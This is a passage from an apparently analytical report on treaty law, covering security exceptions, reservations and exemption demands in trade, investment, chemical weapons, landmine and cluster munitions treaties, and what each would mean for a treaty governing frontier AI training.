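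If it did, the United States might find the emergency argument difficult, since panels have now twice rejected it for tensions short of conflict. It could instead rely on the part of the list covering goods that "directly or indirectly" supply a military establishment. Governments have had similar disputes over dual-use goods, but none led to a ruling. Brazil restricted imports of lithium compounds because some have uses in nuclear energy, and the United States replied that its exporters sold them for ordinary commercial purposes. The European Union later objected to Brazilian controls on industrial nitrocellulose, an ingredient of printing ink and nail varnish. Brazil answered that the substance was dangerous whatever its intended use. A chip in a commercial data centre raises the same difficulty, because the buyer can use the same machine to train models for a bank and for an army. In the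 Russian case, the WTO panel suggested that a panel can determine, as a question of fact, whether goods are linked to military supply.

### Clauses with and without "it considers"

In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled on a security exception that lacked the words "it considers". Nicaragua had sued the United States for supporting an armed rebellion, mining its harbours and imposing a trade embargo, partly under a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between them. The treaty allowed measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests, whereas Article XXI of the GATT allows a party to take action "it considers necessary". The Court relied on this contrast and held that the party was not the sole judge of necessity under the treaty. It found that mining the harbours could not have been necessary. It reached the same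 conclusion about the embargo, which began in May 1985, because Washington had criticised Nicaragua's policies for years and the Court saw no evidence that they had become a threat at that point. The Court reviewed a similar clause just as strictly in 2003, in a case about US attacks on Iranian oil platforms.

The treaty clause in *Djibouti v. France* (2008) left the judgment to the state. The two countries had agreed to help each other in criminal investigations, but either could refuse a request if it considered that compliance was likely to harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. Djibouti asked France for its file on the 1995 death in Djibouti of Bernard Borrel, a French judge. A French investigating judge refused because the file contained material from the intelligence services.

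The Court held that France had very wide discretion but had to exercise it in good faith. It accepted that the judge's reasons fell within the clause. But France had breached a separate article of the treaty, which required reasons for any refusal, because it had not given them to Djibouti. The Court's only remedy was to declare this breach, and Djibouti did not get the file. A state may therefore be entitled to withhold information but still have to explain why.

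Investment tribunals repeatedly interpreted a security clause without the words "it considers" in cases arising from Argentina's economic crisis of 2001–2002. The government had ended the peso's fixed rate against the dollar and frozen utility prices. US investors claimed compensation under a 1991 investment treaty, which allowed measures "necessary" for public order or essential security. Argentina argued that it could decide for itself whether its measures were necessary, but the tribunals disagreed.

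The tribunals hearing claims against Argentina then reached different results on much the same facts. The *CMS*, *Enron* and *Sempra* tribunals held Argentina liable. The *LG&E* tribunal excused it for about seventeen months of the crisis, and the *Continental Casualty* tribunal accepted most of its defence. In 2010 a review committee annulled the *Sempra* award because the tribunal had failed to apply the treaty's own clause. So although full review prevents a state from excusing itself, it doesn't make the outcome predictable. The *LG&E* tribunal added that even a self-judging clause would have been subject to review for good faith.

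### A clause that tells the tribunal what to find

The United States has responded to rulings like these by tightening its treaty language. Its recent investment treaties usually protect measures that a party "considers necessary" for its essential security interests and omit the GATT's list of circumstances. Some go further. A footnote in the trade agreement between the United States and Colombia provides that if a party invokes the exception in arbitration, "the tribunal or panel hearing the matter shall find that the exception applies".

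Colombia relied on this wording in *Angel Samuel Seda and others v. Republic of Colombia*, a 2024 award from ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment arbitration. IISD's *Colombia successfully invokes essential security interest exception* sets out the facts. American investors had put money into a luxury property project in Medellín. The attorney general's office had first affirmed that the land was unencumbered. A convicted drug trafficker, apparently a previous owner, then alleged that local cartels had extorted the land from him. Proceedings to confiscate it followed, and the investors claimed compensation.

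The blog post *Angel Samuel Seda and Others v Colombia* describes the award as the first publicly known one on an exception containing the words "it considers necessary". The investors argued that invoking the clause neither affected the tribunal's power to hear the case nor released Colombia from paying compensation. The tribunal held that, despite the footnote, it could review whether Colombia had invoked the clause in good faith. It found that Colombia had, and dismissed the whole case.

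*One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, a post on an international law blog, criticises the tribunal for setting the standard for a non-reviewable clause so high that even the parties' plain instruction did not meet it. The tribunal acknowledged that it could not restrict the states' power to define the exception but, according to the post, did so anyway. The objection has force because the footnote seems to add nothing to "it considers necessary" if good-faith review applies either way. One defence of the tribunal's reading is that two governments do not lightly agree to protect bad faith. But an award binds only the parties to it, and a later tribunal could take the footnote literally.

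### The case for self-judgment

States invoke security exceptions in situations that trade lawyers are poorly placed to assess. The relevant evidence is often classified, and governments perceive threats differently. Russia told the panel that the WTO could not determine what threatened a sovereign state or which secrets it could safely reveal. A tribunal that condemns a measure a government regards as vital also risks weakening its own institution, because the government may well ignore the ruling. When the European Communities challenged US sanctions on firms trading with Cuba in 1996, the United States warned that a panel would pose serious risks to the young WTO. The parties suspended the case and negotiated a settlement.

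Supporters can also point to a long period of restraint. Pinchis Paulsen's *The Making of the GATT Security Exception* quotes a statement that no government invoked the emergency clause in the GATT's first ten years, despite the Berlin airlift, the Korean War and the closing of the Suez Canal. The WTO panel in the Russian case reviewed later practice and found that most invocations concerned armed conflict or acute international crisis rather than disguised protectionism. But in 1975, for example, Sweden justified import quotas on shoes by its need to keep a footwear industry for wartime.

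### The case for good-faith review

If a government could end a case by citing security, its duties would last only as long as it wished. The panel in the Russian case considered this contrary to the security and predictability that the trade system exists to provide. It also examined the 1947 negotiations, in which the US delegation drafted the clause. The delegation had voted down a proposal by the US War Department's representative to let each member interpret the exception for itself and to keep such disputes out of the settlement system. At the conference, an American delegate said that too wide an exception "would permit anything under the sun". *The First Generation of National Security Exceptions*, a book chapter on the GATT clause, also concludes from the wording, purpose and drafting history that the drafters never meant the discretion to be unlimited.

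However, the same delegate also said that nobody could claim a member was violating the charter by acting under the security article, though a member harmed by the action should be able to seek some redress. The United States now takes a similar position. According to *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2*, it regards a "non-violation" claim as the only redress for security measures. In such a claim, a state argues that a lawful measure has deprived it of benefits it could expect from the treaty. The complaining state may obtain compensation, but the other state can keep the measure.

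Events since 2016 have weakened the argument that states use security exceptions with restraint. The WTO existed for 24 years before a panel ruled on a security exception, and panels then issued seven such reports between 2019 and 2022. In 2018, nine members complained about the US metal tariffs. These figures cover only disputes, because nobody systematically records how often states invoke the exceptions. GATT members agreed in 1982 to inform each other of security measures as fully as possible, but Ukraine pointed out that Russia had notified none of the restrictions in its case.

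A change in procedure explains only part of the increase. Before 1989 a government could block a panel or limit what it examined. When Nicaragua challenged the US embargo at the GATT in the 1980s, the United States agreed to a panel only on condition that the panel would not judge the security defence. Since 1995 a respondent has had almost no way to stop a panel, yet for two decades governments still settled these disputes or let them lapse. The sharper change came when states began using the exception for broad economic measures. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, warns that the exceptions will become the rules if such use becomes normal.

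A tribunal should probably review whether a state invoked the exception in good faith, but let the state judge whether its measure was necessary. This kind of review did not require Russia to reveal military secrets, and it identified a Saudi measure that had no connection with the stated threat. It does little to restrain a government with a plausible security motive, and nothing to restrain one that can block a ruling by appealing to a body with no members. An AI treaty with the same clause would therefore need to specify who hears disputes and what happens if a party refuses to take part.

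### What each wording would allow under an AI treaty

Suppose a treaty required governments to report every training run above a set amount of compute, have outside experts test the resulting model, and admit inspectors. Any party could use any of the exceptions below, but some would release the defence ministry in Project A, with its classified frontier model, from much more of the treaty than others would.

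| Wording of the exception | What the ministry could do | What other parties could contest |
|---|---|---|
| Measures "necessary" for essential security | Skip outside testing only if no adequate alternative existed, such as testers with security clearance | The interest, the necessity and the facts |
| Measures "it considers necessary", in listed circumstances | Skip testing when a listed circumstance applied, such as an armed conflict | Whether the circumstance existed, and good faith |
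| Measures "it considers necessary", with no list | Skip testing in peacetime too, for as long as it saw a threat | Good faith, including whether the measure could plausibly help |
| The same, with an instruction to find that the exception applies | The same, and ask the tribunal to end the case at once | Possibly good faith, if the tribunal followed *Seda* |
| Information whose disclosure "it considers" contrary to essential security | Withhold the location, the compute figures and the test results | Probably good faith, though no WTO panel has settled the point |

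The list matters most in the second row. Negotiators who copied the GATT's list would import terms written for the arms trade, such as "traffic", which does not describe training a model in one's own data centre. If they added "military AI" to the list, the ministry could use the exception permanently, and the list would do little to limit it. Project B, in which a company supplies the same model to banks and to an intelligence agency, would raise the same problem as the Brazilian lithium. The government might argue that publishing test results for the commercial model would expose weaknesses in the agency's copy. A tribunal could easily find that plausible, and might then accept an exemption for a product that millions of civilians use.

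The information clause deserves more attention than it has had in trade law. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* finds that no panel has explicitly defined how a member's right to withhold information affects the review of that member's use of Article XXI. This gap is tolerable in trade because tariffs and closed borders are public. In the Russian case, the panel could use UN resolutions and Ukraine's own report to fill in what Russia would not tell it. A secret training run leaves no such record, and most duties in an AI treaty would probably be duties to disclose. A party that may withhold whatever it considers sensitive could comply with the treaty while reporting nothing about its military models. Inspection rules that protect secrets could narrow the clause, as could a rule limiting it to declared emergencies.

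*Djibouti v. France* suggests a smaller safeguard, requiring a party to say that it is refusing and to explain why in general terms. Without that duty, other governments could not tell whether a ministry was withholding a report or had no training run to report.

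## Reservations and no-reservations clauses in arms control treaties

Any party can invoke a security exception when a threat arises, but a reservation helps only the state that makes it. When it joins, that state has to decide what to exclude and tell the other parties in writing. Several arms control treaties forbid reservations so that the same terms bind every party, and the Council of Europe's AI convention forbids all but one kind. Governments have still found ways to keep some of their security work out of such treaties.

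### How a reservation takes effect

Article 19 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to make a reservation when it signs, ratifies or accedes to a treaty, unless the treaty forbids reservations or permits only other kinds. If neither bar applies, the reservation must still be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A state that makes a reservation when it signs must confirm it when it ratifies. It can withdraw the reservation at any time without other states' consent.

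The other parties may accept a reservation or object to it. A state is treated as accepting if it has not objected within twelve months or by the time it joins the treaty, whichever is later. Suppose state R joins an AI treaty but reserves the right not to report training runs in its military laboratories, and three other parties each react differently.

| Reaction | Result between that state and R |
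|---|---|
| S says nothing for a year | Neither reports its military training runs to the other, and all other duties apply |
| T objects but lets the treaty apply between itself and R | The same in practice, because the reporting duty lapses "to the extent of the reservation" |
| U objects and declares that the treaty will not apply between itself and R | Neither owes the other anything, including reports on civilian training runs |

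S, T and U still owe one another full reports. By objecting, T records its disapproval but gains no information, and U loses R's civilian reports as well. So when a reservation only removes a duty, the other parties have little legal reason to object.

The rules are stricter for some treaties negotiated by only a few states. A reservation needs every party's acceptance if the number of negotiating states and the treaty's purpose show that each state agreed to be bound only because all parties would apply the whole treaty. An AI treaty among the few states that can train frontier models might well meet this test, and any one of them could then block a reservation for military laboratories.

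The object-and-purpose test comes from a 1951 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice. The Soviet Union and several of its allies wanted to join the Genocide Convention without accepting the Court's jurisdiction over disputes, and some other states objected. Until then, a state could usually join a treaty with a reservation only if every existing party agreed. By seven votes to five, the Court advised that a state could become a party despite objections if its reservation was compatible with the convention's object and purpose. The majority reasoned that the drafters wanted wide membership but would not have sacrificed the convention's object to "a vain desire to secure as many participants as possible".

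The Court left each party to judge compatibility for itself. Four of the dissenting judges argued that such a test could not give consistent results, and they had a point. One government may see military training runs as the main danger an AI treaty addresses, while another sees the treaty as a consumer safety measure that military work hardly affects. The International Law Commission's 2011 Guide to Practice narrows the question somewhat by treating a reservation as incompatible if it affects an essential element of the treaty in a way that impairs the treaty's reason for existing. By that standard, a reservation for military laboratories would probably be incompatible with a treaty that aimed to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model unobserved.

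### What happens to an invalid reservation

The Vienna Convention does not settle what happens when a state makes a forbidden reservation. Under the Guide to Practice, the reservation is null and void, whether or not another state objects. An earlier draft by the International Law Commission would have made such a reservation permissible if no party objected after the treaty's depositary had expressly informed them all of it.

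If the reservation is void, the Guide to Practice makes the state's status as a party depend on the state's intention. It presumes that the state is a full party, but the state can rebut this by declaring that it does not want to be bound without its reservation. If a treaty's monitoring body finds the reservation invalid, a state that wants to make this declaration should do so within twelve months.

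The presumption that a state remains bound by a treaty without its invalid reservation was controversial. When the UN Human Rights Committee took a similar position in 1994, the United States, Britain and France protested that a state cannot owe duties it never accepted. The Guide to Practice meets much of this objection by letting the state leave, but that also limits how well it protects a treaty. A government might give up an invalid reservation for its military laboratories to remain a party, but if it cared more about secrecy, it could declare that it was no longer one. The Guide is also not binding, so a government could reject the presumption.

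### The right to retaliate under the Geneva Protocol

The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not making or storing them. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, traces this limit partly to the protocol's drafting at a conference on the arms trade. The United States had first proposed restricting exports of poisonous gases. Delegates had no good way to tell commercial chemicals from military ones, and countries without a chemical industry feared being defenceless against neighbours that had one. A ban on use avoided both problems.

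In its 1926 reservation to the Geneva Protocol, France declared that the protocol bound it only towards other parties, and would cease to bind it towards any enemy whose armed forces or allies violated the protocol. Many governments followed this model. According to *Geneva Protocol*, a page by NTI, an American non-profit organisation that works to reduce the threat of weapons of mass destruction, these reservations and the protocol's own wording turned it into an agreement against first use.

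The parties to the Geneva Protocol agreed to be bound "as between themselves", which Zanders reads as making it a contract that no longer applies once an enemy breaks it. On his reading, the reservations mostly emphasised the right to retaliate that states already had. They did make explicit that if one member of an alliance used gas, a state with France's reservation could use gas against another member that had not.

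A right to retaliate is useful only to a government that has the weapons, so the reservations also gave states a reason to keep stockpiles. Neither the protocol nor the reservations required states to declare these stocks or admit inspectors, so other governments had to guess whether an arsenal was for retaliation or for a first strike.

The remaining ban was still of some use. Iraq had reserved the right to retaliate, but its reservation did not cover first use, which Iraq was accused of in its war with Iran in the 1980s. Zanders notes that the protocol provided the legal basis for the UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating such allegations.

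### How many states withdrew

The best count comes from a study of customary law for the International Committee of the Red Cross, first published in 2005. Its chapter *Biological Weapons (Rule 73)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) reports that 37 states had reserved a right to retaliate and that 17 had withdrawn their reservations. Of the remaining 20, all but Angola and Israel belonged to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans possession, so those 18 could no longer lawfully retaliate with biological weapons.

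The number of retaliation reservations still in force is uncertain, though it is clearly well below 37. Zanders writes that most parties have now withdrawn their reservations, but NTI still names 23 states with reservations on a page that it stopped updating in April 2026. NTI's list includes reservations on other subjects, such as Syria's, which, according to an older list reposted by ProCon, only denied that joining the protocol meant recognising Israel.

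Most of the remaining reservations to the 1925 Geneva Protocol have little legal effect. All the states on NTI's list except Israel and North Korea belong to the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, whose parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons. Zanders says states withdrew reservations to avoid contradicting that convention and the Biological Weapons Convention. The UN General Assembly's *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2024) called on states that still have reservations to withdraw them. The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous*, records that Honduras joined in 2025 and Andorra in 2026, both without reservations.

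The United States shows how a reservation can narrow before it disappears. It ratified the Geneva Protocol only in April 1975, after it had renounced biological weapons, and reserved only the right to retaliate with chemical weapons. In each case, governments gave up the right to retaliate after they had decided to give up the weapons, and that decision seems to have mattered more than criticism of the reservations. A state that used a reservation to exempt its military AI work would probably keep the reservation until it had accepted limits on that work for other reasons.

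### Reservation clauses compared

Later drafters mostly tried to write treaty text that would prevent this kind of reservation. The third column below lists what each treaty's obligations still don't cover.

| Treaty | Reservations it allows | Security work that the text leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | None to the articles. Reservations to the annexes must be compatible with the object and purpose | Military uses of chemicals that do not rely on their toxicity as a method of warfare |
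| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996, not in force) | None to the treaty or its annexes. Reservations to its protocol must be compatible with the object and purpose | Weapons research that involves no nuclear explosion |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | None | None |
| Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | Any that are compatible with the object and purpose | Arms that a state moves abroad for its own use and continues to own |
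| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Only the federal-state reservation | National security activities and matters of national defence |

Three of these treaties ban or restrict a particular kind of weapon, and all three forbid reservations to their main articles, as does the 1997 landmine treaty. If one party kept a right to test or use the weapon, its rivals would have a reason to demand the same right. The Arms Trade Treaty allows reservations more freely. It regulates a trade that its parties intend to continue, so one exporter's reservation harms the others' security less.

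The Council of Europe convention's reservations clause is almost as strict as that of a weapons ban, but its security exclusions are the widest in the table. The only reservation it allows is for federations whose central government cannot legislate on everything. Such a state may adjust its obligations to its constitutional division of powers. Where its constituent states have jurisdiction and the constitution does not oblige them to legislate, the federal government informs them of the convention's provisions and encourages them to act. The convention must still apply to the central government. A federation could therefore use the reservation for a regional police force but not for a national ministry, although the separate exclusions already exempt the ministry's defence and security work.

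### The US conditions on the Chemical Weapons Convention

The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, subject to 28 conditions. The first required the President to inform the other parties that the Senate reserved its right under the US Constitution to approve treaties with reservations, despite the convention's no-reservations clause. The United States filed no reservation to the convention's articles, so nobody had to decide whether one would have been void.

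Another Senate condition required the President to certify, before ratifying, that no sample collected in the United States would go to a laboratory abroad. Congress wrote the same ban into the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Inspectors from the convention's organisation in The Hague normally analyse chemical samples on site, but they may send them to laboratories off site if necessary. At least two laboratories approved by the organisation must then examine them.

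The rules on sampling are in an annex, and the convention permits reservations to its annexes if they are compatible with its object and purpose. According to the UN depositary's record, the United States ratified on the condition that no samples be sent abroad. That condition works as a reservation to the annex, so the other parties could examine it and object if they thought it incompatible.

The 1998 act also lets the President refuse an inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The President alone decides whether the threat exists, and the word "may" makes the standard low, but a refusal must be consistent with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons. The convention gives its parties no such right, though it allows a host to shield sensitive equipment and papers during a visit. Congress in effect added a self-judging security exception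 for the United States, and because it did so by statute, the other parties had no reservation to object to.

The Senate used an understanding for tear gas and other riot control agents. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids their use "as a method of warfare" but does not define the phrase. As a further condition, the Senate required the President to certify that the convention did not restrict American use of these agents in certain peacekeeping and other operations, even against combatants. The statement is an understanding if the phrase can reasonably be read that way. Otherwise it is a reservation, and the International Law Commission explains in its commentary that it remains one even if the treaty forbids it. No international court has ruled on the American reading.

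### Imitation and the reply to it

The conditions drew criticism from supporters of the convention. Amy Smithson of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, warned in *Rudderless* (1998) that other governments would copy the American exemptions, making inspections less reliable. If a country suspected of hiding a weapons programme refused to let samples leave its territory, the United States would have little basis to object.

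This argument is stronger for the power to refuse inspections because of the law of reservations. A reservation such as the condition on samples gives other parties the same freedom towards the United States, at least in principle. The power to refuse inspections exists only in a domestic statute, which gives other parties no such freedom. A government that wants equal treatment has to pass a similar law, and that law may restrict inspections requested by any party, including those that never limited their own duties.

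Defenders of the conditions replied that the convention would probably have failed in the Senate without them. Supporters could lose no more than seven votes, and the United States held one of the two largest declared stockpiles of chemical weapons, so its absence would have weakened the convention. Defenders could also argue that the power to refuse an inspection is discretionary and that American laboratories approved by the organisation can analyse the samples. No President is publicly known to have used this power.

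The political part of this reply is persuasive, but the technical part is weaker. Sending samples to outside laboratories is meant to give other governments results they can trust, and they may not trust two American laboratories to test a disputed American sample. The lack of refusals is also limited evidence. Most inspections under the convention are routine visits to declared sites. A President is most likely to refuse a challenge inspection, because it may reach an undeclared site, and no party is publicly known to have requested one.

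The statutory power to refuse an inspection also does not change what the United States owes the other parties. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a state from citing domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty. If a President refused an inspection that the treaty required, the refusal would be lawful in the United States but would breach the treaty. For an AI treaty, the practical danger is that officials would obey the domestic law and keep inspectors out of a classified data centre, even though the inspectors would have a good legal case for entry.

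### Statements that the AI convention still permits

The AI convention bans reservations but allows other unilateral statements. In one of these, a party declares how it will deal with private companies, and it can amend this declaration at any time. A party could therefore first apply the convention's principles to AI companies and later switch to looser measures, even though general law would restrict a late reservation with the same effect. The new measures would still have to conform with the convention's object and purpose.

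The declarations are already part of the ratification process. The EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) reproduces the proposed decision by which the European Union would join the treaty and approve a set of declarations for the Secretary General. These declarations are useful to other parties because they show which option a party has chosen where the treaty left the choice open.

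A party may also specify the territories to which the convention applies. A government could leave out an overseas territory and might then argue that the convention did not cover a data centre there. That argument would be weak if a ministry ran the data centre from the capital, since the convention covers the activities of public authorities, but stronger if a company established in the territory ran it. A ban on reservations would not close this gap, so negotiators who wanted a frontier AI treaty to cover all large data centres would have to address it separately.

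### Whether a no-reservations clause protects an AI treaty

Supporters of no-reservations clauses can argue that the clauses prevent a treaty from breaking up into many bilateral bargains. The AI convention's clause does this for the activities the convention covers. A party cannot exclude its tax authority or its ordinary policing, and it cannot opt out of setting up an independent body to oversee compliance. It must also report on its measures within two years of joining and periodically after that. Without the clause, parties could make reservations to each of these duties, and other parties would have little incentive to resist.

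A no-reservations clause has no effect on work that the treaty excludes. Project A, the defence ministry that trains its own frontier model in secret, needs no reservation because the convention does not cover national defence. Its government can truthfully announce that it joined without reservations, and someone who knew only that might think the convention covered the ministry's model.

A broad exclusion also makes disguised reservations harder to identify. Suppose a party declared that the training run in Project B, which produced one model for both banks and an intelligence agency, was "related to" its national security. Under a treaty with no security exclusion, that declaration would clearly remove a duty, and it would be void if the treaty banned reservations. Under the AI convention, the party could present it as an interpretation of words already in the text. Other parties could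 contest that reading, but the convention only requires the parties to seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so the dispute might never reach a court.

The exclusion is also harder to remove than a reservation. A state can withdraw a reservation with a single notice, as 17 states had done under the Geneva Protocol by the time of the Red Cross study. Removing the exclusion would require an amendment to the AI convention, which needs approval by the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers and then acceptance by every party. A government that changed its mind about secrecy could apply the convention's standards to its own military work, but it could not by itself bring that work under the treaty or give other parties a right to complain about it.

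If negotiators concluded that some states would never accept duties for their military laboratories, they could keep those laboratories within the treaty's scope but permit one specified reservation for them. Other governments would then know which states had used it, and the states that had not would owe one another full reports. But the largest military powers would probably all make the reservation. They would then owe each other no more limits on military work than under a treaty with a general exclusion, and smaller states might see no reason to accept stricter duties than the major powers.

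A time limit on reservations would reduce this risk a little. According to Gaudreau in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, a draft additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions included a clause under which any reservation would have lapsed after five years unless the state renewed it. The diplomatic conference dropped the clause and relied on the Vienna Convention's general rules. Under an AI treaty with such a clause, a government could keep renewing its reservation, but it would have to do so publicly every five years, and a new administration could let the reservation expire.

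## Exemption demands in the landmine and cluster munitions treaties

The United States offered to join the 1997 landmine treaty if the other governments granted it exemptions, and they refused. In 2008 many of the same governments banned cluster munitions and made two concessions to military needs. The two treaties are the best historical evidence on what states gain or lose by granting exemptions in exchange for participation.

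### The American demands at Oslo

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near it. In the mid-1990s the US State Department estimated that these mines killed or maimed more than 26,000 people a year, according to a leading campaigner's account published by the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank. Governments first tried to address mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons. The mine talks worked by consensus, and in May 1996 they produced rules that limited the use of mines without banning them. *Washington's response to the Ottawa Land Mines Process*, by Kirkey, describes how eight frustrated states had already begun to meet separately. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged governments to agree on a complete ban by the end of 1997.

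The United States participated fully only in the last round, held in Oslo in September 1997. According to Leklem's *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*, it decided to do so on 18 August, two weeks before that round opened. The Institute for Policy Studies lists five American demands.

| Demand | What it would have allowed | What the treaty provides |
|---|---|---|
| Exception for Korea | Continued use and stockpiling on the peninsula | No geographic exception |
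| Changed definition | Anti-tank packs that also scatter antipersonnel mines | A ban on these packs |
| Optional nine-year delay | Keeping mines while the Pentagon looked for substitutes | Four years to destroy stocks, ten to clear mined land |
| Opt-out clause | Leaving the treaty if attacked | No withdrawal takes effect during an armed conflict |
| Reservations | Joining without accepting every article | No reservations |

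The demand about Korea rested on a military argument. In *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, Clinton (1997) said that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a million North Korean soldiers a short distance from Seoul, and that mines would slow an attack until reinforcements came. He added that the mines lay in marked fields where no civilians lived. The Christian Science Monitor's *World Corners US on Land Mine Pact* cites official estimates that an invasion would kill 6,000 more Americans and South Koreans without the mines. Human Rights Watch replied that the US military's own archives showed that antipersonnel mines were not essential to Korea's defence.

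The dispute over the definition concerned American anti-tank systems that scatter antipersonnel mines around the anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from clearing a path. The White House's *Landmines and Anti-Tank Munitions* (1997) calls these smaller mines "anti-handling devices", a category that the treaty allows. But the draft allowed only devices that were part of the anti-tank mine, linked or attached to it, or placed under it. The United States proposed adding "or near", which would have exempted three of its weapon systems from the ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*. Velin's *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (1997) reports that one negotiator compared this to painting the word "dog" on a cow.

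Clinton complained that the treaty explicitly permitted other countries' anti-tank systems while banning America's. He had a point, because the anti-handling devices the treaty allowed can also kill a civilian who disturbs a mine. Campaigners disliked that exception too, and argued that a device counted as a banned mine if an unintentional act could set it off. In 2000 the signatories had still not clarified which devices this covered.

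During the conference the American delegation dropped the Korean exception and relied on the nine-year delay. The Spokesman-Review calculated that this delay and the treaty's ten-year phase-out could together have postponed full compliance by up to 19 years. Canada's prime minister called Clinton to discuss dropping every demand except a long delay, which angered campaigners and the firmest supporters of a ban. On 16 September the delegation asked for another 24 hours. The next day its leader, Eric Newsom, said he had not found enough support, and the conference approved the draft, as RFE/RL (1997) reported. Clinton announced the same day that he would not sign.

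### Why the other governments refused

The conference could adopt decisions by a two-thirds majority, so the United States had no veto. About a third of the ninety full participants were African states, some of which, including Angola and Mozambique, had among the worst mine problems in the world. Velin reports that the African states together could stop any concession from reaching two thirds. The chairman never called a vote, but the American delegation knew it would lose one.

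Other governments would also have had reason to ask for any exception the United States received. Venezuela wanted to use mines in "exceptional situations" when its security and territory were seriously threatened. Kuwait and Turkey said that the text failed to address their security needs, and Finland, an observer, rejected the treaty for the time being. A party that accepted an exception for one dangerous border would have struggled to explain why another did not qualify.

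Delegates thought Russia and China would refuse any clear ban, so concessions would at best have brought in the United States. Australia, Germany and Spain would still have accepted some of the American demands, and Japan wanted states to be able to delay carrying out their duties. Axworthy responded that supporters of the ban "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation.

Even with the exemptions, American ratification was doubtful. It required the approval of two thirds of the US Senate, and the chairman of the Senate's foreign relations committee, Jesse Helms, praised Clinton's refusal to sign. Disarmament Diplomacy's *The Campaign to Ban Landmines* (1997) quotes his view that any treaty banning self-destructing "smart" mines was "a 'dumb' treaty". In 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty, which Clinton had signed. The landmine treaty could have included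 an exception for Korea and still not have been ratified by the United States.

### The clauses that resulted

Article 19 of the landmine treaty forbids reservations, so a state cannot use one to protect its joint operations with states outside the treaty. The treaty has no specific provision on such operations, and its ban on assisting anyone to use mines worried America's allies. In response, Australia, Britain and Canada declared on ratification that merely taking part in joint operations would not breach the treaty.

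Article 3 of the landmine treaty contains an exception for training, although Axworthy said the treaty had no exceptions. Any party may keep or transfer mines to develop and teach methods of detecting, clearing and destroying them. Each party decides how many it needs, within "the minimum number absolutely necessary", and must report the types and quantities every year, which lets the other parties see how it uses the exception. Several delegations took the phrase "the minimum number absolutely necessary" to mean a couple of thousand mines. One observer recalled that Italy had elsewhere suggested 200,000, though most delegations did not share that view.

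Article 20 lets a state withdraw on six months' notice, with a full explanation to the other parties and the UN Security Council. If the state is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over. The United States had demanded the opposite, a right to leave when attacked. The rule also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave early, because notice given after war starts would come too late.

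### Two concessions on cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens to scatter smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Submunitions that fail to explode remain dangerous for years, as mines do. After consensus talks stalled in 2006, Norway began a separate negotiation, as Canada had done for landmines. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions without the United States, Russia or China. The convention has clauses on reservations, training stocks and wartime withdrawal similar to those in the landmine treaty.

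The first concession is in the definition. Some artillery shells release a few submunitions that use sensors to find and attack individual vehicles. Article 2 leaves a weapon out of the ban if it has all five of these features:

- fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- a weight of more than four kilograms for each submunition;
- a design in which each submunition detects and engages a single target object;
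- an electronic self-destruction mechanism in each submunition;
- an electronic feature that deactivates each submunition if it does not explode.

A German shell and a Franco-Swedish one, each with two submunitions, meet these criteria, but an American bomb that scatters 40 sensor-guided warheads does not. An expert can check most of the criteria by taking the weapon apart.

Some governments had wanted to exempt cluster munitions with low failure rates instead. Evidence from the 2006 war in Lebanon weakened their case. Manufacturers and armies claimed that fewer than 1% of M85s, a self-destructing type, failed to explode, but researchers who examined strike sites estimated about 10%. The negotiators settled on the design features in the list and did not exempt weapons solely for performing well in tests.

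The second concession, in Article 21, allows parties, their soldiers and their nationals to take part in military operations with states outside the convention that might use cluster munitions. A party still may not make, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use the weapons itself, or expressly request their use where it alone controls the choice of munitions. A British officer could therefore ask an American aircrew for support without breaching the convention, even if the crew chose to use a cluster bomb. In return, each party must encourage outside states to join and make its best efforts to discourage them from using the weapons.

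This clause probably allowed countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan, which plan to fight alongside the United States, to join. Its limits are open to dispute, particularly whether a party may let an ally store or move cluster munitions on its territory. The United States began supplying these munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and some reportedly passed through an American base in Germany, a party to the convention.

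Neither concession persuaded most of the states that later left the landmine treaty to join the cluster munitions convention. Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland never joined. Lithuania did, but in March 2025 it became the first party to leave.

### What changed after the bans

According to USINFO's *Landmine Monitor Report 1999*, 122 states signed the landmine treaty in Ottawa in December 1997, and it entered into force in March 1999. Membership reached 166 states in 2025. Human Rights Watch reported in 2000 that the number of countries producing antipersonnel mines had fallen from 54 to 16, that exports had almost stopped and that states had destroyed some 20 million stockpiled mines. The parties alone have since destroyed more than 55 million. The cluster munitions convention has a little over 110 parties. By the end of 2023, they had destroyed all their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million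 munitions containing about 179 million submunitions.

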